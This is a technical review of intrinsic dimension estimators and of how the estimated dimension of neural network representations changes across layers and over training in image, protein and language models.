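Gride's longer distances help when the data are noisy enough, but not when they are clean. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) compared Gride with MiND, which uses closer neighbours, at noise levels set relative to the size of the neighbourhood. MiND was more accurate without noise, and Gride overtook it between relative noise levels of 0.05 and 0.1. At the highest level, 0.4, the distance-only versions of Gride and MiND overestimated the dimension by 8.7 and 12.0 percent respectively, so longer distances reduced the overestimate but did not remove it.

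### Why high dimensions come out too low

The plateau rule can fail even without noise. On Doimo's evenly filled cubes in two and five dimensions, Gride's curve was almost flat at the true value over several orders of magnitude of N/k̄. In 50 dimensions, the estimate fell only from 34 to 30 while the neighbour ranks grew sixteenfold, so someone who did not know the true dimension might well accept a value in the low thirties.

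The error comes mainly from the edges of the cube. For example, if points are spread evenly along a line segment, a ball of radius 0.1 around a point 0.1 from one end covers a length of 0.2. A ball of radius 0.3 should cover three times as much, but it extends past the end of the segment and covers only 0.4. The covered length doubles while the radius triples, which implies a dimension of log 2 / log 3, or 0.63, instead of 1. Near an edge, a point's next neighbour tends to be farther away because part of the space where it could have been is empty. This makes the distance ratio too large, which lowers the estimated dimension.

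In a square with sides of length 1, only 4 percent of the area lies within 0.01 of an edge, but in a 50-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, 64 percent of the volume lies that close to a face. With 32,000 points in 50 dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour is, by the scaling rule, about 81 percent as far away as its farthest point, so the ball that reaches from a point to its nearest neighbour almost always extends beyond the cube.

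The 14-dimensional cube for which TwoNN gave about 14 had no edges. Facco and colleagues treated its opposite faces as joined, so that a ball leaving through one face re-enters through the other. (Their text describes the error on ordinary cubes as an overestimation, but Doimo's results and the argument above point the other way.)

The ratios also contain very little information about dimension when the dimension is high. Denti and colleagues show that, under the Poisson model, the second neighbour is on average d/(d − 1) times as far away as the first. This is 1.020 in 50 dimensions and 1.030 in 34, so a 1 percent distortion in the ratios is enough to change the estimate from one to the other. They conclude that estimates for high-dimensional data are lower bounds on the true dimension.

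That is a good default for network representations with estimated IDs in the tens, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. Binnie and colleagues also find widespread underestimation, which researchers commonly attribute to edges and too few samples. However, they point out that data do not concentrate near the edges of every shape, so the error need not keep growing with dimension. They often find overestimation on the set of rotations of n-dimensional space.

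### Three real datasets

Doimo ran the same six estimators on three standard benchmarks. The first is a set of 6,742 MNIST images of the handwritten digit 1, for which researchers consider an ID of 8 to 11 plausible. With every estimator, the ID rose from 8 to 13 as the neighbourhoods shrank. The curve passes through the whole plausible range without levelling off, so it gives no reason to prefer one value over another.

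The ISOMAP faces are 698 images of a face that vary in horizontal rotation, vertical rotation and lighting direction, so the ID should be three. Gride and TwoNN gave a steady 3.5 at small scales. In larger neighbourhoods, the estimate rose to about four, and ESS gave 5.8. Noise cannot explain this rise, because its influence shrinks as neighbourhoods grow. Curvature can explain it, although random error may also contribute with so few images.

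ISOLET, a set of 7,797 recordings of spoken letters, has an accepted ID of 16 to 22. Gride's curve for this dataset rises and then falls. Near its peak, it stays at 17.2 ± 0.5 while N/k̄ goes from 650 to 2,500. TwoNN and DANCo have similar flat stretches at 16.0 ± 0.7, but at larger scales.

A flat stretch of this kind is weaker evidence than the plateau rule suggests. Any smooth curve is nearly flat at its peak, including one where an upward and a downward error balance. The stretch also covers a tiny range of distances, because although N/k̄ changes by a factor of almost four, the neighbourhood's radius in 17 dimensions changes by only about 8 percent. Facco and colleagues found a plateau at 13.4 for images of the digit 2, using subsets of 300 to 500 points. The radius changes by about 4 percent over that range. Their original argument required the same estimate at 10σ and at 100σ, a tenfold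 range of distances that no realistic sample can cover in such high dimensions.

### Narrow intervals around wrong values

A confidence interval does not show whether the scale is right. Gride estimated the dimension of Doimo's two-dimensional data as 1.930 ± 0.001, which is off by 70 times the stated margin. Higher neighbour ranks narrow the interval, but they also use larger balls, which reach the edges of the data more often and push the estimate further below the true value.

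Doimo recommends comparing the observed ratios with the predicted ones, which can expose the problem. We plot the cumulative distribution of the observed ratios beside the one the model predicts for the estimated dimension. If the model holds, the two curves coincide. In Doimo's two-dimensional test, the data had more large ratios than predicted, as edges would produce, and the mismatch was worse with the 256th neighbour than with the 64th. Doimo treats the plot as a visual check that can rule out bad fits, and considers a general quantitative rule hard to state.

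Di Noia and colleagues turn a similar comparison into a statistical test, but one of their experiments shows that a good fit doesn't guarantee a correct estimate either. They placed 20,000 points with very uneven density on a Möbius strip, a twisted two-dimensional band, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in 20 dimensions. They estimated the ID in balls of a fixed radius. In small balls, the density was nearly constant and the model fitted well, but noise inflated the estimate. As the radius grew, the estimate fell steadily with no plateau at two, and the fit got worse. Choosing the scale with the best fit would therefore have given an ID well above the true value of two.

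### When there is no plateau

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives an algorithm that searches for a range of settings with stable estimates and, if it finds none, reports the mean estimate over all the settings tried. That mean depends on where the range of settings starts and ends if the curve slopes steadily, as it does for the digit 1.

Comparisons between layers are more informative when they state one scale and use it throughout. Doimo found that ID estimates for the image classifier ResNet152 fell as neighbourhoods grew, most steeply where the ID was high, and compared all the layers at ranks (2, 4). The differences between layers therefore apply to that scale and would probably be smaller at a larger one. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* chooses k separately for each model and checkpoint, which keeps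 every estimate on a stable part of its own curve of ID against k but compares the estimates at different scales.

Another approach applies PCA in balls of increasing radius, and can recognise curvature as well as noise. *LatentGandr* (Li, Li et al., 2026) applies it to the vectors that an image generator turns into pictures. Within a ball of radius r, the spread along a true dimension of the surface grows in proportion to r. Curvature bends the surface away from its flat approximation by a distance proportional to r². The method counts the directions whose spread grows fast enough and drops those whose growth is clearly quadratic. On a noisy nine-dimensional sphere in 100 dimensions, the spread grows linearly in nine directions, one direction shows curvature and 90 are noise. For pictures of wild animals, the method gave an ID of five. Unlike a curve of ID estimates, the method can identify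 the cause of a distortion, but the user must set thresholds for the growth rates.

All of these methods need enough points in each neighbourhood. Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019) argue in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* that no existing estimator was reliable when there were too few, and they extend the correlation integral to handle sparse data and strongly curved surfaces.

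### Choosing the neighbourhood point by point

A single k or radius suits some parts of an uneven cloud better than others. Di Noia and colleagues therefore choose a separate neighbourhood for each point, the largest one in which the density looks constant. Their method, ABIDE, adds neighbours one at a time and stops when the density around the next neighbour differs from the density around the point at the 1 percent significance level.

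ABIDE then draws a smaller ball inside each chosen one, with a radius τ times as large, and counts the points in both. In d dimensions, the inner balls should hold a share τ^d of the points. If k_A and k_B are the numbers of points in a point's inner and outer ball, the estimate is

d̂ = log(Σ k_A / Σ k_B) / log τ

If the inner balls have half the radius and hold a quarter of the points, for example, the estimate is two.

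The density test needs the volumes of balls, which depend on the unknown dimension. ABIDE therefore starts from the TwoNN estimate, chooses the neighbourhoods, computes a new ID, and repeats until the value settles, usually within five rounds. In one example, 1,000 points lay along a wavy line with noise. TwoNN estimated a dimension of about two, so the first test checked for constant density in discs, which could not grow much wider than the noise. These discs were still large enough to lower the estimate to about 1.3. With this lower dimension, the next test allowed longer neighbourhoods along the line, and the estimate approached one.

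On the Möbius strip, TwoNN estimated a dimension of about five, while ABIDE estimated 2.35. ABIDE used small neighbourhoods for points near the border and large ones for points in the middle of dense clusters. When the noise was much stronger than 0.001, ABIDE failed too.

Di Noia and colleagues also tried three real datasets. None had a clear plateau at a fixed radius or a fixed k.

| Dataset | Points | TwoNN | ABIDE | Average neighbourhood (k) | p-value of the fit |
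|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptDigits, handwritten digits | 3,823 | 10.43 | 8.05 | 9 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| MNIST, all handwritten digits | 70,000 | 15.19 | 13.47 | 6.5 | 10⁻⁵⁵ |
| Simulated peptide (a small protein fragment) | 3,758 | 6.78 | 5.55 | 10 | 10⁻²⁵ |

Nobody knows the true IDs of these datasets, so the lower values are not necessarily better. The p-values are far too small for the model to hold exactly. Di Noia and colleagues use them only to compare fits, because with thousands of points the test detects even slight departures from the model. The neighbourhoods are also small. In 13 or 14 dimensions, a ball that reaches between the sixth and seventh neighbours is only about 9 percent wider than one that reaches the second, so using the larger ball can do little to reduce the effect of noise.

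ABIDE still leaves some choice of scale, since a significance level stricter than 1 percent gives larger neighbourhoods. It also assumes that the dimension is the same throughout the cloud, and Di Noia and colleagues warn against using it where the dimension varies, as it appears to among the token vectors in *Less is More*.

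## How does the dimension change from layer to layer?

In most trained networks, the estimated ID rises over the early or middle layers and then falls. Some networks have a second peak, and in some the ID rises again just before the output. Researchers have found these shapes with several estimators and at very different scales, but they disagree about what the rise and the fall mean.

### The first layer profiles

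Early work measured dimension in small networks or in single layers of large ones. Ansuini and colleagues measured it at successive layers from input to output. They began with a VGG-16 network, retrained its last layers to recognise 40 computer-generated objects, and showed it 1,440 pictures, 36 views of each object. The ID rose steeply at the first pooling layer, then fell steadily to a very low value in the last hidden layer. The estimates were stable on smaller random subsets of the pictures.

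They then compared 14 classifiers from three families (AlexNet, VGG and ResNet), all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in about 1,000 categories. They drew 500 photographs from each of the seven largest categories and ran TwoNN on each category separately, using random subsets of 450. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the average intrinsic dimension rose to between 100 and 120 at 20 to 40 percent of the network's depth, then fell to around ten at the output. Networks with 11 and 152 layers followed nearly the same curve when plotted against relative depth, while the rise was weaker in AlexNet.

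Ansuini and colleagues treat all values above about 20 as lower bounds, so the exact height of the peak is not reliable. Correcting the underestimates would probably make the peak taller.

They also suggest a reason for the value at the output, which is that ten yes-or-no features are just enough to label 1,000 categories (2¹⁰ = 1,024). This assumes that the output encodes each category in binary, but a network could also place all 1,000 categories along a single line. In the last hidden layer, 2,000 photographs from all categories gave IDs from about 12 in ResNet152 to about 25 in AlexNet, and networks with lower IDs classified new images more accurately.

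Linear measures don't show this pattern. In VGG-16, the number of principal components needed to cover 90 percent of the variance changed similarly across layers whether the network was trained or had random weights. The ID estimated by TwoNN was almost flat across layers with random weights and peaked only after training. The number of coordinates in each layer doesn't explain the peak, because the ID kept rising after that number had started to fall.

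### ResNet152 at nine scales

For ResNet152, Doimo used 90,000 photographs from 300 categories, which gave 200 times as many points per cloud. The nine Gride scales ran from ranks (1, 2) to (256, 512), and the smallest TwoNN subsets held 1/256 of the sample. Gride and TwoNN gave similar values, although TwoNN was less stable at the peak.

The ID was highest at layer 34 of 153, or 22 percent of the depth, within the range that Ansuini and colleagues had found. The peak flattened as the scale grew, but even the largest neighbourhoods tested, which reached the 512th neighbour, contained only about 0.6 percent of the data points.

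At the output, the ID of the whole cloud was about 20. Doimo also estimated the output ID separately for 895 categories, each with 1,300 photographs, and found values from 13 to 29, with an average of 19. A single category therefore has, on average, nearly the same estimated ID as a mixture of 300 categories. This makes sense if a photograph's nearest neighbours at the output mostly belong to its own category, because a small-scale estimate then depends little on how the categories are arranged relative to each other.

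### A second peak in Image GPT

Image GPT comes in three sizes, with 24, 36 and 48 blocks (the repeated units of a transformer). Doimo measured the ID of all three on the same 90,000 photographs, using Gride at ranks (2, 4). The ID had one peak in the small model, as in ResNet152. A second peak began to show in the medium model and was clear in the large one, around blocks 41 to 44. In the large model, the ID was about 24 at the minimum between the peaks and 28 at the second peak. This second peak appeared only late in training.

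Doimo measured Image GPT at a single scale, so that experiment alone cannot show whether the second peak depends on the scale. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, measured the same models on the same photographs at a second scale. They kept a quarter of the points and applied TwoNN, so each neighbourhood covered twice the share of the cloud. The first peak reached a dimension of 25, 28 and 32 in the small, medium and large models, and the medium and large models again had a second, shallower peak. The minimum was about 22, slightly lower than Doimo's value, as the larger neighbourhoods would suggest. This tests only a small change in scale, because doubling the share lengthens the distances by only about 3 percent in 25 dimensions.

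### The position of the peak varies with the images

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained six VGG and ResNet classifiers on each of eleven datasets. Four contained natural images, such as ImageNet photographs and handwritten digits, and seven contained medical scans. They trained each network to tell two classes apart, such as knee X-rays with and without signs of arthritis, and then estimated the ID of the training images at each layer using MLE with 20 neighbours.

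With 1,750 images, the ID peaked on average 57 percent of the way through the network for natural images and 35 percent for medical ones. The paper's table shows that these figures are depths, although its text presents them as peak IDs. Konz and Mazurowski conclude that medical diagnosis typically needs features that are less abstract and that a network can compute in fewer layers.

The individual datasets support this less clearly than the averages do. ImageNet peaked at 40 percent, as did brain MRI, chest X-rays and X-rays of bones and joints. Knee X-rays peaked at 65 percent, as late as CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Prostate MRI peaked at 5 percent, with an ID of only six. Without this dataset, the medical average would also be 40 percent.

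They repeated the experiment with five smaller samples, from 500 to 1,500 images. The average position of the peak stayed between 53 and 63 percent for natural images and between 35 and 38 percent for medical ones. Its height was less stable, with the average peak ID rising from 22 in the smallest sample to 29 in the largest for natural images, and from 17 to 21 for medical ones. Since they kept k at 20, the neighbourhoods also shrank from 4 percent of the cloud to about 1 percent as the sample grew. The networks changed too, because each sample was also the training set.

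### Protein models and language models

Valeriani and colleagues also studied ESM-2, a family of transformers trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They ran 25,299 proteins through three models and represented each protein by the average of its amino acids' vectors. The TwoNN estimates depended least on scale when they used between an eighth and a half of the proteins, so they report results for a quarter.

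The ID peaked in the first third of each network, at about 20, 25 and 32 in models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half of the layers, before rising back towards its value at the input. In these middle layers, the ID was almost the same in all three models, although their vectors ranged from 480 to 2,560 coordinates. Four protein models from other families or training sets had the same three phases.

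Averaging the vectors could have produced part of this pattern, so Valeriani and colleagues compared averaged and full representations in an image classifier. Averaging lowered the ID but did not change the overall shape of the profile.

Cheng and colleagues measured the ID in five language models with 32 layers each: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. The inputs were 20-word passages from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a mixed collection of text. In four of the models, the ID began to rise around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. OPT's peak came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another peak near the output, which was usually smaller than the first but equally high in OLMo. Passages of 128 tokens gave very similar results in Pythia and OPT, and a smaller and a larger Pythia model had the same kind of profile.

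They picked the plateaus by eye and used one pair of ranks for all the layers of a given model and corpus. The pairs ranged from (16, 32) to (128, 256), and (32, 64) was the most common. Halving or doubling the ranks hardly changed the profiles. In 20 dimensions, though, going from half the rank to double it increases the distance by only about 7 percent.

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured intrinsic dimension at a much smaller scale in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*. They used TwoNN, without a scale analysis, on 100-word passages from Wikipedia. All six of their models had a peak in the middle layers, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen also had one near the output. Both studies used the same versions of Llama and Mistral, so the middle peak in these two models appears both with the second neighbour and with neighbours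 beyond the 60th.

Across all these studies, the neighbourhoods differ in size by a factor of more than 250.

| Study | Networks | Points per cloud | Neighbours used | Share of the cloud in each ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | 14 image classifiers | 450 | 1st and 2nd | 0.4% |
| Doimo | ResNet152, Image GPT | 90,000 | 2nd and 4th | 0.004% |
| Konz and Mazurowski | 6 image classifiers | 1,750 | first 20 | 1.1% |
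| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2 | about 6,300 | 1st and 2nd | 0.03% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 5 language models | 10,000 | usually 32nd and 64th | 0.6% |
| Baroni and colleagues | 6 language models | 10,000 | 1st and 2nd | 0.02% |

The dimension rises and then falls in every row, so the pattern does not depend on a single choice of scale. The peak heights are not comparable between rows. For ImageNet photographs in VGG and ResNet networks, for example, the peak was above 100 in the first study but averaged 39 in the third, which used larger neighbourhoods, two categories at a time and differently trained networks.

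### Does the rise come from removing dominant features?

Ansuini and colleagues suspected that the ID of raw photographs is low because a few features, such as overall brightness, vary so much that they hide the variation in the rest. If the first layers remove these features, the remaining variation becomes detectable and the estimated ID rises.

They tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits and whose layer profile has no initial rise. They added a different random amount of brightness to each picture, equal at all its pixels, and trained the network on the result. The ID of the input dropped from about 13 to about 3. The network still classified about 98 percent of the digits correctly, but its layer profile now rose and then fell, like those of the large classifiers.

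The extra brightness hid ten real directions in the data, as the long side of a stretched sheet hides the short one, but it cannot have removed them. They reappeared once the early layers reduced the effect of the brightness. The experiment therefore shows that an ID can rise without the network creating anything new, though it does not prove that this happens with ordinary photographs.

Doimo found some independent support in ResNet152 by estimating how densely the photographs are packed in different parts of each layer's cloud. The raw pixels had structure irrelevant to the categories. By layer 34, where the ID peaks, this structure had disappeared and the cloud had a single dense region. The neighbourhoods there mainly contained simple images with elementary geometrical shapes.

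Konz and Mazurowski similarly interpret the peak as the point where the network has separated the features that matter for the task from those that don't, but has not yet discarded either. If so, the peak ID should correlate with the ID of the raw images, and across their eleven datasets the correlation was 0.89. However, the peak ID was about twice the image ID, and separating existing features should not double their number. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that the networks don't need to compress the data to the true minimum. Alternatively, the estimator may underestimate the image ID because it misses some directions in the pixels, as in the brightness experiment. This would also fit the objection of Schulte and Rügamer, who have a theorem that the true ID cannot rise from layer to layer.

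### Does the rise come from combining words?

Cheng and colleagues interpret the middle peak in language models as the stage where a model first forms an abstract representation of a passage's grammar and meaning. In their simplest test, they shuffled the words of each corpus before cutting it into passages, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys the sentences. The ID then stayed low at all layers. If the peak came from processing individual words, it should still have appeared.

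They chose the scale for the shuffled text separately, with ranks from (8, 16) to (256, 512), which weakens the comparison. In six of the 15 combinations of model and corpus, the shuffled text had larger neighbourhoods than the ordinary text, which may have lowered the estimates for the shuffled text. But for OPT and Pythia on the novels, both versions had the same ranks, and the ordinary text still had the higher peak.

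They next trained small networks, called probes, to find out what information each layer contains. Each probe predicted a property of a sentence from its vector. Two tasks concerned the surface of the sentence: its length, and which word from a list of 1,000 it contained. Three others required some grasp of grammar or meaning. These were to detect two swapped words, two clauses in the wrong order, and a word replaced at random. Accuracy on the surface tasks fell as the ID rose, although the probes got better again at identifying words after the peak. On the other three tasks, accuracy was generally at or near its maximum within the peak.

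The results for OPT make this more convincing. Its peak, its loss of information about length, and its best results on grammar and meaning all come about ten layers later than in the other models. The pattern also extended to two practical tasks. Simple linear classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive or whether a comment is toxic reached their final accuracy within the peak.

Accuracy stayed high in later layers while the ID fell. The ID peak therefore marks where the information first becomes easy to read, but a high ID isn't necessary for it to remain so.

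To compare layers without choosing a task, Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. For each point i, we take its nearest neighbour in representation A and look up the rank of that neighbour, counted outward from i, in representation B. Over N points, the measure is

Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) · Σ (rank in B of i's nearest neighbour in A)

The imbalance from A to B is near 0 when neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and near 1 when A gives no information about which points are close together in B. In most models, the imbalance from each layer to the first layer had a local peak around the ID peak, so passages that were neighbours there had often been far apart in the first layer. The different language models also had similar neighbourhoods in their high-ID layers, though this similarity also appeared in other layers.

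Models whose peak started earlier were better at predicting the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the average prediction error (p = 0.01). The evidence that higher peaks go with better prediction was weaker (p = 0.09). These figures come from 15 data points but only five models, and OPT's late peak is an outlier, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

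### Sentences that differ in one respect

Baroni and colleagues compared sets of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, whereas shuffled text differs from ordinary text in many ways at once. In their largest contrast, four clauses are joined either by "and", which puts them side by side, or by "that", which nests each clause inside the one before. They generated 50,000 pairs, with the same nouns and verbs in both sentences of each pair.

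The ID was the same for both sets in the early layers. In five of the six models, the curves separated within the middle peak or just before it, and from then on the nested sentences had the higher ID. In Qwen, the curves separated much earlier. The difference was weaker with three clauses, and absent or very small with two.

Two other contrasts were less closely tied to the peak. In "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", a clause interrupts the main sentence, which makes it harder for people to process than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The interrupted version had a higher ID mostly before the peak. After the peak, the difference disappeared, and in four models it reversed. Ambiguous sentences tended to have a slightly higher ID than unambiguous ones at most depths, with no clear change at the peak. If the peak were a general stage of language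 processing, all three differences should have appeared there. The results suggest that the peak reflects something narrower, the building of nested structure.

Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, removing layers within the peak changed the predictions for the clause-joining sentences unusually often. Neither of the other two contrasts showed this effect at the peak. This is evidence that the layers in the peak matter for these sentences, but showing that their high ID matters would require an experiment that limits the dimension and leaves the rest of the layer's work intact. Cheng and colleagues list such experiments as future work.

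Brain recordings provide a test that doesn't depend on a list of linguistic tasks. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* compared language models with brain scans and, according to Joshi and colleagues, found that the representations at the ID peak were the most brain-like. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* extends the question to speech models. It uses a separately chosen k for each model and checkpoint, which is a bigger problem for comparing peak heights between models than for finding the layer with the highest ID within one model.

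### What happens during the fall

The obvious explanation for the fall in image classifiers is that the network discards differences between images of the same category. To test whether the fall depends on a real relationship between images and labels, Ansuini and colleagues trained their small digit network on randomly assigned labels, which it could memorise but not predict for new images. With these labels, the ID rose through the second half of the network instead of falling, and almost reached the number of coordinates in the output layer.

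In ResNet152, however, the ID starts to fall long before the network groups most images by category. Doimo measured the share of each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to the same category as the photograph. The ID peaked at layer 34, but at layer 142 this share was still only 10 percent. It then jumped to 72 percent in the last few layers.

Valeriani and colleagues used the same kind of count on transformers and found that neighbourhoods were most meaningful where the ID was low. For ESM-2, they measured the share of a protein's ten nearest neighbours that were its distant evolutionary relatives. This share was close to zero at the input, grew through the ID peak, and reached about 80 percent in the low-ID layers that followed. By the last hidden layer it had dropped to 40 percent. In the large Image GPT, the share of neighbours from the same category was highest, at 35 percent,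 near the ID minimum between the two peaks. In a preliminary test on the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, sentences of similar sentiment were also closest together at the first ID minimum after a peak.

This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who associate meaning with the peak and not with the valley after it. They suggest that the methods may explain part of the disagreement, since they trained probes on the last token's vector, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens and counted neighbours. The choice between probes and neighbour counts could matter a great deal, because a trained probe can pick out a property that accounts for a tiny part of the distance between two points, while a neighbour count finds the property only if it largely determines which points are close. Both results would follow if a model first makes meaning readable, among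 many other features, and then drops the other features until meaning dominates the distances. Cheng and colleagues' probes stay accurate after the peak, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has confirmed it by running both tests on the same vectors.

A data point's nearest neighbours also change most in the layers where the ID is high. In the first 40 percent of ESM-2's layers, each layer replaced about half of a protein's nearest neighbours. In the larger models' low-ID layers, more than 90 percent of the neighbours stayed the same from one layer to the next.

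Joshi and colleagues link the fall in ID to the model's choice of an answer. At each layer, they passed the last token's vector through the model's final matrix, which scores possible next tokens, and checked whether the scores already favoured the right option in a multiple-choice question. In most of their 28 models, confident answers began to appear close to the ID peak. Larger models tended to peak earlier and end with a lower ID, and adding worked examples to the prompt made the rise and fall steeper.

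When a model answers a multiple-choice question, its output only has to identify one of a few letters. An image classifier also needs to output little more than a category, and in both cases the ID ends low. ESM-2 has to recover particular amino acids, and Valeriani and colleagues attribute its final rise in ID to this task. Image GPT has to produce pixels, and its ID is about the same at the output as at the input. Language models processing ordinary passages have to select from tens of thousands of possible tokens, and Cheng and colleagues found that information about specific words became easier to extract again after the main peak. They did not analyse the second peak further, so its link to the choice of the next word is a guess.

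## How does the dimension change over the course of training?

The hump-shaped layer profile usually forms early in training. After that, the estimated ID falls in some layers, stays level in others, and in some networks keeps rising to the end. For language models, the published trajectories differ both in the first thousand training steps and near the end. Some of this conflict is explained by differences in when each series of checkpoints begins, and the rest may come from the choice of vectors.

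### Two image networks

Doimo trained ResNet152 on ImageNet for 90 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and computed its layer profile seven times: before training, after epochs 1, 5, 8, 13 and 55, and at the end. The profiles use 90,000 photographs and Gride at ranks (2, 4). The figure's caption in the thesis begins with "Image GPT", but the text and the epochs are for ResNet152.

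The untrained network's ID profile sloped downwards, with no hump. ID fell from 45 to 18 after the first convolutional layer, which scans the picture with small filters. Ansuini and colleagues found an almost flat profile in an untrained VGG-16, so random weights do not always have this effect.

The ID reached its peak in all layers within the first 8 to 13 epochs, and the hump appeared. Over the remaining 85 percent or so of training, the ID fell steadily in the layers towards the output but hardly changed in the first 10 to 30 layers. The rising side of the final profile therefore formed at the start of training, while the falling side took much longer.

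The checkpoints are too sparse to show what causes the slow fall in ID. Doimo cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten at epochs 30, 60 and 80. The first cut lies between the checkpoints at epochs 13 and 55, and the other two lie between epoch 55 and the end. The profiles would look the same whether the ID drifted down continuously or dropped after each cut.

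Doimo also tracked how densely the photographs are packed in different parts of the output cloud. Early in training, this cloud separated animals from objects. Dense regions for individual categories developed only gradually, once most photographs had similar images as neighbours. This fits with a long compression near the output, although Doimo did not test whether the grouping causes ID to fall.

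Image GPT developed differently, with its first peak forming before its second. Doimo measured the large model's ID on the same photographs and at the same scale after 0, 130,000, 260,000, 520,000 and 1,000,000 iterations, or weight updates. (The caption gives the middle three numbers ten times too high.) By iteration 260,000, the first peak, around layer 12, was complete, but there was no second peak yet. The ID at block 41 rose from 24.3 at that point to 26.3 by iteration 520,000 and 28 by the end, while the minimum after block 23 fell slightly, from 25 to 24.2.

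With 90,000 points, such estimates have a sampling error of only about 0.1, so the random choice of photographs cannot explain these changes. However, the changes were measured in a single training run.

Late training lowered the ID near the output of the classifier and raised it in the late layers of the image generator. Doimo hypothesizes that the generator first learns the abstractions it needs and encodes them in its middle layers, then spends the rest of training refining the details of its pictures. Doimo did not test this hypothesis and says that the two-stage development has no neat interpretation yet.

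### One average for all layers

In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of how dimension changes as language models train. They followed four sizes of Bloom, along with Pythia-2.8B and TinyLlama-1.1B. They shuffled vectors from Wikipedia text, divided them into batches of at least 4,096 and ran TwoNN on each batch. Averaging the estimates over batches and then over all layers gave one number per checkpoint.

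The estimated intrinsic dimension rose sharply early in training and later declined, while the models' performance kept improving. Razzhigaev and colleagues interpret this as the model first spreading information over more dimensions, then compressing it into more compact concepts. For some models, they also tried two other local estimators, and the results correlated with those of TwoNN.

Training usually begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from a low value. The warm-up took 375 million of Bloom's 341 billion training tokens, 3 billion of Pythia's 300 billion, and 4 billion of TinyLlama's 3 trillion. Razzhigaev and colleagues found no relation between these warm-up periods and the rise or decline of the ID. Model size did not determine the ID either, since TinyLlama had a higher ID than the equally large Bloom-1.1B, both at its peak and at the end.

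They also measured the share of a cloud's variance that lies along its strongest direction, and found that this share grew during training before levelling off. As with the stretched sheet, a dominant direction can keep the estimator from detecting others. If the strongest direction's share was already growing when the ID rose, the rise did not come from that direction shrinking. The later decline in ID could partly be an effect of the stretching, with no real loss of directions. Nobody has tested this, and a few extreme vectors could also raise the variance share without affecting most neighbourhoods.

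### The same course, layer by layer

An average over layers cannot show whether their IDs all rise and fall together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the ID of every layer at five checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*. The model is a mixture-of-experts, which sends each token through only a few of the many small subnetworks in a layer. For each layer, they collected 20,000 token vectors from text outside the training data, kept 5,000 at random and ran TwoNN without the largest 10 percent of the ratios. The bottom row of the table below averages their values over all 16 layers.

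| Layer | Step 2,000 | Step 4,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 16,000 | Step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| 9 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| 13 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| Average, layers 1–16 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 9.2 |

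The average ID rises and then falls, as in the earlier study, but few individual layers match it well. The ID of the first five layers was still rising slowly at step 20,000, while that of the last layer fell from the first checkpoint onward. Among the layers in between, deeper ones tended to peak earlier. Layers 6 and 7 peaked at step 16,000, layer 9 at step 10,000, and layers 13 to 15 at step 4,000. Compression thus seems to start at the output and spread back to earlier layers.

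Some of these turning points are uncertain. With 5,000 points, the sampling error is about 1.4 percent, or 0.2 for an ID of 13, and the two highest values for layer 9 differ by less than that. The later declines in the deep layers are much larger than this error. But the data come from only one series of checkpoints and one random sample of tokens, so a second run is needed to confirm the order in which the layers turned.

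The overall shape of the profile hardly changed. At step 2,000, the ID already rose through the early layers, peaked at layer 11 and declined towards the output. By step 20,000, the peak had moved to layer 10. Wang and colleagues checked this because they give larger subnetworks to layers with a higher ID. If the ranking of layers by ID is visible so early, a short trial run is enough to choose the design.

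### Pythia's first thousand steps

None of the networks described so far has a published profile between the random start and step 2,000, except perhaps those of Razzhigaev and colleagues. Pythia's developers released checkpoints from this period, and in them the ID does not simply rise. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, followed Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They estimated the ID by applying TwoNN to the last-token vectors of 10,000 sentences, and repeated each estimate on five samples.

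In all three models, the ID fell sharply before step 1,000. Layers that had similar IDs then diverged. The main experiment used artificial sentences, but passages from the Pile produced a similar dip shortly before step 1,000. Joshi and colleagues found that the ID followed a similar course in Pythia models of several sizes, using prompts that call for a number larger than a given one.

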